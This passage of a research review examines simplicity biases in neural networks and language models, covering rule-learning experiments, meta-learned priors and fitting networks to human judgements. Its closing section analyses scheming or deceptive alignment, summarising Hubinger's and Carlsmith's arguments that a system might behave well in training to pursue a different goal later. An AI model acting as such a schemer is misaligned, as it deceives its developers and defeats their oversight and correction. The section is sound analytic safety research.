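Other results suggest that training itself gives the simpler rule an advantage. Transformers learned order-1 sequences even when these made up only a tenth of the training data. As that share rose, order 3 became steadily harder for them to learn and they tended to rely on the last symbol alone, though larger training batches reduced the problem. The narrowest transformer tested learned order 1 but never order 3. The LSTM, an older type of network, needed much more capacity than a transformer to tell the two orders apart reliably.

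This is similar to the dots task, where networks penalised flexible shapes only if the correct answers in training did. But the transformer applies its preference to a new sequence whose probabilities it did not encounter in training, so the preference works as a prior regardless of where it came from.

### One bit or three?

Commercial language models are trained on an enormous variety of problems, so they might have acquired a similar prior. Deora and colleagues tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits, each labelled 0 or 1. One possible rule copied the first bit, and the other took the majority of three bits. In some prompts, both rules fitted every example but gave different labels for the final string. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the one-bit rule. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule, so its earlier answers were not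 simply due to an inability to detect it.

This experiment tests inductive bias directly, but with only one pair of rules. The simple rule always used the first bit, and GPT-4 may favour whatever comes first in a string. Picking the bit at random would show whether it does. Copying a bit also has a shorter formula and a lower sensitivity than taking a majority, so the result can't show which kind of simplicity affects the model's choice.

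*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* covers many more rules. Its prompts define an invented word, "bnik", through examples about how many of a group's apples Alice has. The word might mean "fewer than 5", which takes one operator, or "between 5 and 10", which takes three. Each prompt gave ten positive and ten negative examples. The researchers tested two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2, with 18 meanings at each of five levels of complexity. From the simplest level to the most complex, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for the smaller Gemma model and from 90% to 74% for the larger Qwen model. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, although each was calculated from only five averages.

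Like Feldman's work on people, this shows that shorter rules are easier to learn, but not that learners prefer them. A meaning with more operators usually divides the numbers in more places, so it is harder to tell from twenty examples where each division falls. A learner that judged every new number by the nearest example would also do worse on such meanings, even if it had no preference for short formulas.

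### Ten models and an alien word

Piantadosi and colleagues' "wudsy" experiment allows a closer comparison, because people and models can learn the same rules from the same examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) turned the shapes into phrases such as "medium blue rectangle". They gave ten language models the same sets of objects that people had seen, and included the correct answers for all earlier sets in the prompt. Of the 112 rules, 34 used only logical combinations of an object's own features. The other 78 also required comparing the object with the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

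The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the examples.

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 69.7% |

The best models were about as accurate as people, but they could have been using different rules. Loo and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to state its current rule each time it classified a set. For rules about the object alone, its answers agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, so the stated rules are probably a fair guide to how it classified the sets. They compared GPT-4's stated rules with the most probable rules under a probabilistic language-of-thought model fitted to people's answers. The last column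 of the table shows how many of the known labels GPT-4's rule explained. The language-of-thought model's rule explained all of them in these four cases.

| True rule | GPT-4's stated rule | Language-of-thought model's rule | Labels GPT-4's rule explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | Circle or blue | 100% |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle | Blue or small | 70% |
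| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | Circle if, and only if, yellow or green | 71% |
| Same colour as another object | Large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | Same colour as an object of another size or shape | 39% |

GPT-4's rules were generally longer. They often listed the features of objects that had turned out to be wudsy, even where a shorter rule would cover them all. After the last set, GPT-4's rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the rules about the object alone, compared with 82.4% for the language-of-thought model. For rules that depended on other objects in the set, GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule, while the language-of-thought model found one 22.7% of the time. None of GPT-4's final rules mentioned other objects.

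Rules of the form "one or the other but not both" are especially informative because they can be short despite their high sensitivity. GPT-4 failed to state a good approximation to any of the three in Loo and colleagues' examples, but it could apparently still apply such rules. When it only had to classify objects, its accuracy was within or above the middle range of people's on at least three-quarters of all rules, and it was not in the bottom quarter on any of the 34 rules about the object alone. Its failure to state the rules may therefore not reflect a bias towards low sensitivity.

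It is unclear whether people have a stronger preference for short rules than GPT-4 does, because nobody has a usable record of the rules people had in mind. The descriptions that Piantadosi and colleagues collected were much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be following. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also patch a rule with extra conditions whenever a new example contradicts it. If so, the short rules of the language-of-thought model would be less like people's rules than GPT-4's are.

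To compare learning object by object, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 7B, training it further on people's answers. On new sequences of objects, this model explained 84.8% of the variation in how often people called an object wudsy, significantly more than the language-of-thought model. Another copy, tuned on the correct labels, labelled objects more accurately but explained only 57.6% of the variation. The model tuned on people's answers also tended to make mistakes on the same objects as people and to recover at the same points.

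The tuning taught the model more than facts about individual rules. When Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the tuning, the model predicted people's answers on those rules about as well as a model that had trained on them. But tuning did not improve its predictions on new rules about which colour was in the majority or minority in a set, a notion that none of the 112 rules had used.

This result is strong evidence of how well a language model can imitate human learning, but weaker evidence of the bias a model has before tuning. In an earlier study by Kevin Ellis, the figure for GPT-4 without tuning was about 42%. The comparison with the language-of-thought model is fair in that both models were fitted to human answers, but the tuning changed about 2% of Gemma's weights, which is well over 100 million.

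### Explanations that are longer than necessary

The rules in these experiments are short enough to find by trying a few possibilities. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, made the search harder. They invented families of creatures, hid some of the facts about them, and asked models for hypotheses to explain a list of observations. In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, every sorple is a dropant, every dropant is a gomper, and Angela is a gomper. David, Brian and Angela are all rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy. One model gave this answer but added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows.

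Sun and Saparov scored an answer as valid if it explained every observation, and as simplest if it exactly matched the hidden facts. They also gave each valid answer a quality score, which is the average number of times its hypotheses help explain something, divided by the same average for the hidden facts. In one of their examples, the three hidden facts help nine times in total, an average of three. A valid answer with five hypotheses has a total of ten, an average of two, so its quality is 2/3.

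With a single hidden fact and one level of creatures, every model was right more than 80% of the time by both standards. With several hidden facts and no worked examples or special prompts, adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. With four levels, at least a fifth of each model's answers were valid, but very few were the simplest. The models often repeated an observation as its own explanation or reversed a relation, as in "all mammals are cats".

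A later revision of the study added o3 and GPT-5.4, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-5.4 is the most recent model in any of the experiments here. Both did consistently better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, and nearly all their answers to the easier problems were valid. But fewer of their answers were the simplest than were valid, and the share that were simplest fell faster as the problems grew. So even more capable models sometimes gave an explanation that worked when a shorter one was available.

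One reason may be that the prompts asked for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but didn't ask for as few hypotheses as possible. A model may also prefer the simplest explanation but fail to find it, a difficulty Chater and Vitányi raised about people. Adding eight worked examples with problems of the same size made the simplest answers more common at three and four levels, so part of the difficulty was identifying what kind of answer to look for.

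Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human parsimony, but they didn't ask people to solve the problems. Instead, three people with graduate degrees picked the best of three ready-made explanations for each of 100 problems. Their choices agreed with the quality score 79% of the time, and with a simple score based on length 51% of the time. This agreement supports the quality score but doesn't show how often people would find the simplest explanation themselves.

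Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and models the same problem, based on an imaginary ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Learners saw only comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln is better than Einstein. They then answered questions about every pair, in both directions.

Of 72 people, 54 learned the comparisons well enough to be included, and they averaged between 86% and 90% on the final questions. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 67B, all fine-tuned on the comparisons, learned them perfectly but averaged 73% to 79%. When a question reversed the order of the names in a comparison they had learned, the models did no better than chance. The models did better when the comparisons were in the prompt, but still worse than people, even with step-by-step reasoning.

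Many people had turned the comparisons into a single ranked list without being told to. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the rest and answered faster. The list is also the shorter description, because specifying one of the 120 possible rankings of five people takes about seven bits, while storing separate answers for all ten pairs takes ten. Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the finished list in its prompt, so it could use the list but hadn't produced it on its own.

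All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and models that reason at length might well write out the ranking. The study is still useful because it shows that a learner can fit its examples perfectly without looking for the short description that would extend them to new questions, whereas a simplicity prior is supposed to do both together.

### Naming colours

Language models can also be too simple. Languages divide the range of colours in different ways, and a larger vocabulary is more precise but takes more bits to use. For instance, four equally common words with sharp boundaries carry two bits each, and eight carry three. A set of colour words is efficient if no other set conveys more information about colour with the same number of bits. Most human languages come close to this limit, though their colour vocabularies differ in complexity.

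Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name 330 standard colours in English. Many used simpler systems of colour words than English speakers do. Larger instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, generally came closer to English speakers' systems, and Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came closest.

Models that name colours in English may only be repeating what they have read. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore used a version of the game of Telephone with invented words such as "feglu". A model saw a few of 330 colours with randomly assigned words, then labelled all 330. A sample of its labels became the examples for the next round, and so on. Small preferences build up over the rounds. In theory, if the learners are identical Bayesians, the chain eventually produces each system of words with the probability that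 their prior assigns to it.

Earlier chains of human learners had turned random labels into orderly, efficient systems like those of real languages. The models' labels also became more efficient and more humanlike, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of complexity found in people's systems. The other models drifted towards systems with little detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports something similar for everyday categories. The language models it tests form much the same broad categories as people, but they miss finer distinctions and compress information more.

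Whether language models favour simplicity more or less than people do depends on the task. Most of them simplified colour words more than people did, but GPT-4's stated rules about shapes were longer than those of a model fitted to people. A single number for the strength of a simplicity prior would not predict both results.

### Did models get the preference from us?

A language model could favour simple rules because of its architecture, because its training data are full of simple patterns, or because the people who wrote those data favour simple rules themselves. The architecture contributes something, since Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained versions of GPT-2 favour repetitive sequences. Training made this preference much stronger. But the architecture alone doesn't seem to be enough for in-context learning, because Deora and colleagues' transformers used simple rules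 only after training on them. The way transformers learn also seems to help, since only a small share of the training data had to involve simple rules.

The preference for simple rules doesn't require training on human text either, because Deora and colleagues' transformers had never seen any. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tests for the same preference in models that forecast numerical series. It gives each model two continuations of a series, one with extra components, and measures how often the model favours the simpler one. This adds little, because the extra components depart more and more obviously from the earlier pattern, until almost any competent forecaster would reject them.

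Text probably has more influence on which rules are simple for a model. Loo and colleagues cite Ellis's finding that the probabilities a language model assigns to rules stated in English are a good prior for the rules people think of. Models also pick up expectations about particular subjects from text. In the chess task, models did worse when the ranking put Elvis Presley above Albert Einstein, and the effect was statistically clear only in the models.

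Imel and Zaslavsky argue that their models were not just copying, since no existing text linked invented words such as "feglu" to colours. These words do prevent a model from reciting colour terms, but it has still learned a lot about colours. If it treats "feglu" as a stand-in for "red", it will recreate a human category from memory. They partly answer this objection by showing that Gemini also develops orderly categories in a very different domain.

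The last two explanations are hard to separate using existing language models, because the simple patterns in their training data are mostly ones that people noticed and wrote down. Small transformers like Deora and colleagues' would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one group on sequences whose most common rules are easy for people, such as copying a bit, and another on equally compressible sequences whose most common rules are parity rules. They would then give both groups examples that fit both an easy rule and a parity rule. If each group followed the kind of rule it had seen most often in training, its simplicity prior would come from its data, and a model trained on human text would get much of its prior from the people who wrote that text.

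## Can human biases be built into a neural network?

Researchers can change a network's inductive bias without redesigning the network. They can train it on many small learning problems drawn from a chosen prior, fit its internal representations to human judgements of similarity, or make its internal activity resemble another network's. Each method has made networks more accurate on new examples, but only the second uses human judgements. A network that has already had plenty of good training usually gains less.

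### Distilling a prior

Meta-learning means training a network on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. In 2023 Lake and Baroni used it to teach a network to combine familiar words in new ways. According to *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), they changed the words' meanings at random in every training episode, so memorising them did not help. The network then scored well on two standard tests of recombination, and on a task, also given to people, of learning instructions from a few examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) objects that the network still makes unsystematic errors.

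McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning to transfer a particular simplicity prior. Their method has three steps:

1. Write down the prior. They used a grammar that builds formal languages (sets of strings that follow an exact rule) from basic operations such as "one or more copies of" and "either of". For example, an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B gives ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable.
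2. Draw languages at random from this prior, and draw strings from each language.
3. Copy the network, train the copy briefly on strings from one language, and measure its errors on other strings from that language. Then adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would make fewer errors after the same training. Repeat this 25,000 times with different languages.

The result is a set of starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths compared an LSTM that started from these weights (the distilled network) with an otherwise identical one that started from random weights. They tested both on 56 languages left out of the third step. An earlier Bayesian program by Yang and Piantadosi could learn many of these languages from a few strings. In the study's 2023 preprint, the randomly initialised network needs about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to do equally well, while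 the distilled network nearly matches the program. The distilled network took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

The next test used 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The table gives each network's perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

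| Share of the text used | Hidden units per layer | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 10.8% |
| 1/2 | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3.0% |
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |

The first row is the largest improvement McCoy and Griffiths found. With the full text, the difference is statistically clear but tiny, and even the full text is only 8.5 million words, which is very little by the standards of language models. The distillation also worked less well on transformers.

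The bias had a visible effect on two features of English that resemble operations in the prior. One operation repeats a unit any number of times, and the distilled network handled deeply nested sentences better, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Another puts the same string in two places, and the distilled network assigned a higher probability to a sentence being repeated. The two networks performed much more similarly on other kinds of grammar. In one set of tests, they scored 73.3% and 73.2% once the nested sentences were left out. The bias therefore carried over to English mainly where English resembles the formal languages.

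### Did the network acquire a simplicity prior?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that simplicity explains the benefits of meta-learning. They built 5,000 formal languages and trained some networks on mostly simple ones and others on mostly complex ones. If meta-learning transfers the prior behind its examples, the networks trained on complex languages should have done worse afterwards, but the two groups did equally well.

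They then used a single language for meta-learning. A language such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where each string has equal numbers of as, bs and cs, helped at least as much as the 5,000 languages did, even though a prior with all its probability on one language should be useless for learning any other. Languages with simpler structure, such as any number of as, gave no consistent benefit. None of this training helped a GRU, a relative of the LSTM that cannot learn to count in the same way. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-learning gives an LSTM reusable mechanisms such as a counter, though they did not look for the counter inside the network.

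The inductive bias may still have changed. The network may have acquired the prior's basic operations without its penalty for using more of them. If counting becomes a basic operation, for example, rules that involve counting become simple for the network.

A second objection is that the bias may not last. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) says that meta-learned starting weights act like a Bayesian prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) replies that a starting point is not a prior, because nothing in the later training rewards the network for staying near it.

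Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 10, and the data fit best when it is 16. If each training step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, the weight is 12.9 after three steps. A Bayesian whose prior is centred on 10 might reach a similar compromise. After 20 steps the weight is 15.9, and the starting point hardly matters. The Bayesian would also move towards 16 with more data, but not with more computation on the same data.

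McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the training strings, depending on the number of strings. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network overfitted. Its errors on the training strings kept falling while its errors on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

They also tested the network on much longer strings. In the language aⁿbⁿ, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths' measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it correctly predicted where a string would end only for strings with up to 38 a's. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. The Bayesian program had learned the exact rule, which works at any length.

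In this test, only about one string in 25,000 has more than 25 a's, and about one in five million has more than 38, so the network's mistakes would almost never show up on typical strings. The network had learned to count well past its longest training example, but only approximately, and a hundred times as much data barely helped.

It is also unclear how closely this prior matches human biases. McCoy and Griffiths took most of its operations from a standard notation for text patterns, and they note that researchers disagree about which biases children bring to language. Their experiment shows that researchers can transfer at least part of a bias to a neural network if they can write that bias down. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applies the method to concepts, where the choice of prior can rest on firmer evidence,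 such as Piantadosi and colleagues' experiment with "wudsy".

### Fitting representations to human judgements

Nobody can write down the prior for most of what people know. An alternative is to train a network to reproduce the pattern in many human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out.

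A vision network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the similarity S of two pictures can be calculated from their lists. For pictures i, j and k, the network's probability that i and j belong together, with k as the odd one out, is

e^S(i,j) ÷ [e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k)].

If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, the cat and a fish 1, and the dog and the fish 0, the fish has a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the dog 24% and the cat 9%.

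Muttenthaler and colleagues began with SigLIP, a large network trained on captioned images. They kept its weights fixed and fitted a simple transformation of the lists of numbers it uses to represent images, so that the resulting probabilities matched people's choices and how much people disagreed. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model can exceed about 66.7% because people are inconsistent.

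The adjusted network then acted as a teacher. It gave probabilities for ten million sets of three photographs from ImageNet, and other networks were trained to match those probabilities. A penalty kept these students' weights close to their original values, to preserve what they had already learned. Before this training, one student represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which share their colours and textures. Afterwards it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

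To test learning from few examples, the researchers froze each student and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled picture per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They also tested the students on changed inputs. Every student improved when, for instance, a classifier was trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. The gains were smaller for blurred or noisy photographs and for drawings, where the SigLIP students got slightly worse.

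### What did the human judgements add?

The students could have improved simply by learning from a strong teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained other copies with the original SigLIP as the teacher and no human judgements. The table shows how often each student picked the same odd one out as people.

| Student | Before training | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
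|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

The human data clearly made the students' judgements more like people's. It contributed much less to learning from one example, where most of the gain came from the teacher and the training method. Even there, it improved accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. For the tests with changed inputs, the reported baseline is the student before any of this training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on those tests is due to the human data.

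The students generalised beyond the original human judgements. Those judgements used only one picture of each kind of object, so nobody had compared two red pandas or two golf carts. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the pairs of pictures within such categories on which the two versions of a student disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the contents of each pair were. Every person agreed more with the version that had learned from human data. That version also tended to be less certain about the sets of pictures that took people longer to judge, although it had not been trained on response times.

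When the researchers trained two of the students directly on the human choices, without a teacher, the students' accuracy after one example usually fell below its original level. The effect on new material was also uneven. Agreement with people improved for animals and cars, but the human data made no apparent difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect that the original pictures included too few of these objects.

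Larger networks gained more from the procedure. With ten examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for a network with 22 million weights and by 8.3 points for one with 305 million. But SigLIP2, a newer model with better original training, gained less than SigLIP, and on altered or unusual images the effect was negligible or harmful. Better ordinary training may therefore provide some of the same benefits. The human structure was added at the end of training, so these experiments don't show whether it would survive further large-scale training.

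To find out whether a student model learns a new class as a person would, we would have to compare its mistakes with a person's after both had seen the same few examples. Better accuracy on the class doesn't show this. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgements contain errors and vary between people and cultures, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

### Matching another network's activity

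Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, transfer a bias from one network, the guide, to another, the target. Their method works as follows:

1. Show both networks the same batch of inputs.
2. In each layer of the guide, measure how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs. Do the same in a corresponding layer of the target.
3. Compare the two tables of similarities with a score called CKA, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated.
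4. Change the target's weights to reduce its errors on the task plus the sum of (1 − CKA) over the layers. The guide never changes.

The networks can have different designs because the method compares similarities between inputs instead of individual units. The guide can even have random weights, in which case it contains no information about the task and the target can learn only from the guide's architecture.

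In the main experiment, the target was a 50-layer fully connected network, a design that overfits photographs almost immediately. The guide was ResNet-18, whose layers detect local visual patterns. The table also includes other pairs of networks. For photographs, it shows how often the right answer was among the network's top five guesses.

| Target and task | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
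|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected network, photographs | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Wide fully connected network, photographs | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Recurrent network, copying a sequence | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, parity | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

The untrained ResNet-18 scores 0.24% on photographs by itself, but as a guide it raised the deep network's score from 1.7% to 13.1%. Although that is still far too low to be useful, the improvement shows that one architecture's bias can help another. On parity, however, the transformer improved only with a guide that had already learned the task.

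The targets also acquired some of their guides' specific characteristics. Subramaniam and colleagues guided one fully connected network with ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer, then measured how much the two targets' errors overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. The overlap was the same as that between the two guides' errors, so guidance did more than make the targets generally better.

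Guidance doesn't have to continue throughout training. When the researchers removed the guide after 150 steps, the deep network still avoided its usual overfitting. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) go further. They replace a guide's layers one at a time, matching each new layer to the old one's activity, and then train the resulting network normally. A fully connected network made from ResNet-18 in this way classified 62.1% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess. A fully connected network trained for the same number of steps without the matching reached 40.0%, and ResNet-18 itself reached 69.7%.

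*Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung, 2026) provides the best test of how long the bias lasts. The researchers matched each target network to an untrained guide, discarded the guide, and trained the target normally for 100 passes through the data. The comparison networks were trained for 101 passes without a guide. Targets with deeper guides gained up to about four percentage points on ImageNet and stayed closer to their guides throughout training. Guides with the same design as the target made little difference, so the gain depended on the guide's architecture.

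They also explain how similarities between inputs can affect learning. If the network's output layer starts at zero, the first training step changes its output for input i by

−η × [K(i,1)G(1) + K(i,2)G(2) + …],

where η is the step size, K(i,j) is the similarity between inputs i and j, and G(j) says how the output for j should change to reduce the error. For example, suppose a network represents a husky as nine times as similar to a wolf as to a poodle. Correcting an error on the wolf then changes the answer for the husky nine times as much as correcting an equal error on the poodle. The formula covers only the first step, but it shows why changing a network's similarities can change its inductive bias. It also suggests how human similarity judgements could affect what a network learns from a single labelled picture.

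This method has the best evidence that a bias can outlast ordinary training, although ImageNet is small compared with the data used to train current AI systems. It works for both images and text, but each experiment matched and tested the networks on the same kind of data. None of the experiments used human data. A guide could pass on a human bias only if it already had one, and a network fitted to similarity judgements might work as such a guide.

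### From grammar and pictures to values

Success in grammar or vision does not show that these methods would work for values. McCoy and Griffiths could generate as many languages as they liked, with an exact rule for which strings belonged to each, but no comparable grammar generates human values. Muttenthaler and colleagues had millions of answers to one easy question, but judgements about right and wrong would be harder to collect in such numbers. Those judgements also depend on context, which the similarity model ignores.

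Coverage would also matter more for moral judgements than for pictures. If a network's similarities match people's less closely for vegetables than for animals, the result is a few misclassified pictures. A similar gap in its moral judgements could go unnoticed until the system met a situation unlike any in its training. As a first test, researchers could fit a network to people's judgements about some kinds of moral case, continue its ordinary training, and then try it on kinds of case the judgements did not cover.

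Muttenthaler and colleagues call their networks "human-aligned", meaning that the networks group pictures as people do, but they have no goals. A system that acts in the world could represent human judgements accurately and still not act on them, so researchers would have to test its choices as well as its representations.

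## Does a preference for simplicity favour aligned or misaligned goals?

A system can represent what people want very accurately and still pursue something else. In the extreme case, called scheming or deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Some researchers argue that a preference for simplicity makes scheming likely, since a schemer's goal can be simpler than the one its developers intended. Nobody has measured this difference in simplicity in a real network, and the intended goal could be the simpler one. There is better evidence for a more ordinary danger, that a learner settles on a simple but slightly wrong rule and keeps it until it has seen enough data. But the mathematics behind this danger can just as easily favour the rule that developers want.

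### The case for expecting schemers

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) imagines training so varied and demanding that only a system that fully understands what its developers want can do well. Three kinds of system would then score perfectly. Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible, an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher.

| Kind of system | Comparison | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal has to specify |
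|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Jesus Christ | It has the intended goal | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Martin Luther | It aims to find out what its developers want and do it | Where to look for what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | Blaise Pascal | Good behaviour serves some other goal | Any long-term goal |

(Pascal argued that the chance of heaven or hell is reason enough to live as a believer.)

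All three kinds of system behave identically in training, so only the prior can distinguish them. Hubinger divides each system into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. The first two have to be about equally good in all three, so any difference in description length comes from the goal. The intended goal may take many bits to state, but a schemer's goal can be as short as "gold coins, for ever", because the system can work out while it is running that it should please its developers for now. As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the descriptions of the aligned systems get longer, while the schemer's does not.

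The argument is weaker when the intended goal is simple. This is partly why Hubinger expects less scheming from models that have only learned to predict text than from models trained to win human approval.

The argument so far assumes that training ends in much the same place whatever route it takes. Hubinger also considers the case where the route matters. Early in training, a system learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge. It comes to understand the training process before these substitutes are perfect. Perfecting them would take many small corrections, each improving performance less than the last. Turning one of them into a long-term goal might take a single change, after which the system has its own reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger's best guess is that training leads to schemers on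 either account, though he concedes that researchers understand the inductive biases of neural networks poorly. The second account doesn't depend on simplicity, so the objections below don't affect most of it.

### How many bits would a schemer save?

In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a longer report on scheming, Carlsmith (2023) tries to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. He supposes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out honesty would save only about a millionth of the network's parameters.

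A schemer can't be simpler by leaving out the concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it. The relevant complexity is therefore what it takes to turn a concept the system already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to grasp, but for somebody who understands both, pursuing it needn't take a longer instruction. Similarly, if a network's goal is a pointer to a concept it already has, the pointer could be equally short for both.

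Some pointers might still be longer than others. If a network kept its concepts in a numbered list, "concept 15" would take fewer bits than "concept 125,355". A schemer's goal could be any suitable concept near the top of the list, while the intended goal might be much further down. But even with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. If the intended goal's pointer is of about average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of a trillion-parameter model.

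How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on why networks prefer simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that simpler algorithms leave more parameters free for other work, in which case 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But under the standard simplicity prior, a 50-bit advantage makes the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times more probable, and ordinary training data could not offset this because both goals fit all of the data. If probability fell only as fast as the upper bound on probability in Valle Pérez and colleagues' seven-bit network, the simpler goal would be about half a million times more probable. Nobody knows whether a similar rate applies to goals in a large network, so the small share of parameters does not show that the advantage is negligible.

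Hubinger also measures the difficulty in bits, describing developers as some number of bits "underwater". Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one against an aligned system, and a modest change to training might overcome them. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether. Hubinger doesn't estimate which figure is closer to the truth.

The schemer also has to work out when to pretend and when to stop. Hubinger counts this as extra running time, not extra description length, because the system can derive what its developers want whenever it needs to. Carlsmith replies that such reasoning may need parameters too. If it takes 50 bits more than an honest system's reasoning, the schemer's simplicity advantage disappears.

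Hubinger agrees that a learner with a strong preference for fast computation would favour honest systems, but doubts that developers could impose that preference without losing too much performance. The evidence is a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that fitted the training data perfectly did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. Hubinger infers that real data favour short programs over fast ones. The inference is weak because a network's size limits both the length of the programs it can hold and the amount of computation it can do, so the experiment can't separate speed from simplicity.

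Carlsmith also points out that if training selected goals by simplicity alone, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be "maximise hydrogen" even if its training was all about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe. A network might instead more easily adopt goals that featured in its training, but that would favour the intended goal, which featured there more than any other.

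### Counting goals

Hubinger also presents the argument as a count. There is only one way to be Christ, several ways to be Luther, and as many ways to be Pascal as there are things to care about. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parody. A network that generalises has to do something specific on new inputs, while one that only memorises can do anything there, so there are far more ways to memorise than to generalise. By the counting argument's logic, training should almost always produce useless networks. In one case the paper describes, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that match those examples has over 430 million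 digits, and practically all of these functions fail on new sums. Yet trained networks do learn to add, even though the experiments with random labels showed that networks can memorise without generalising.

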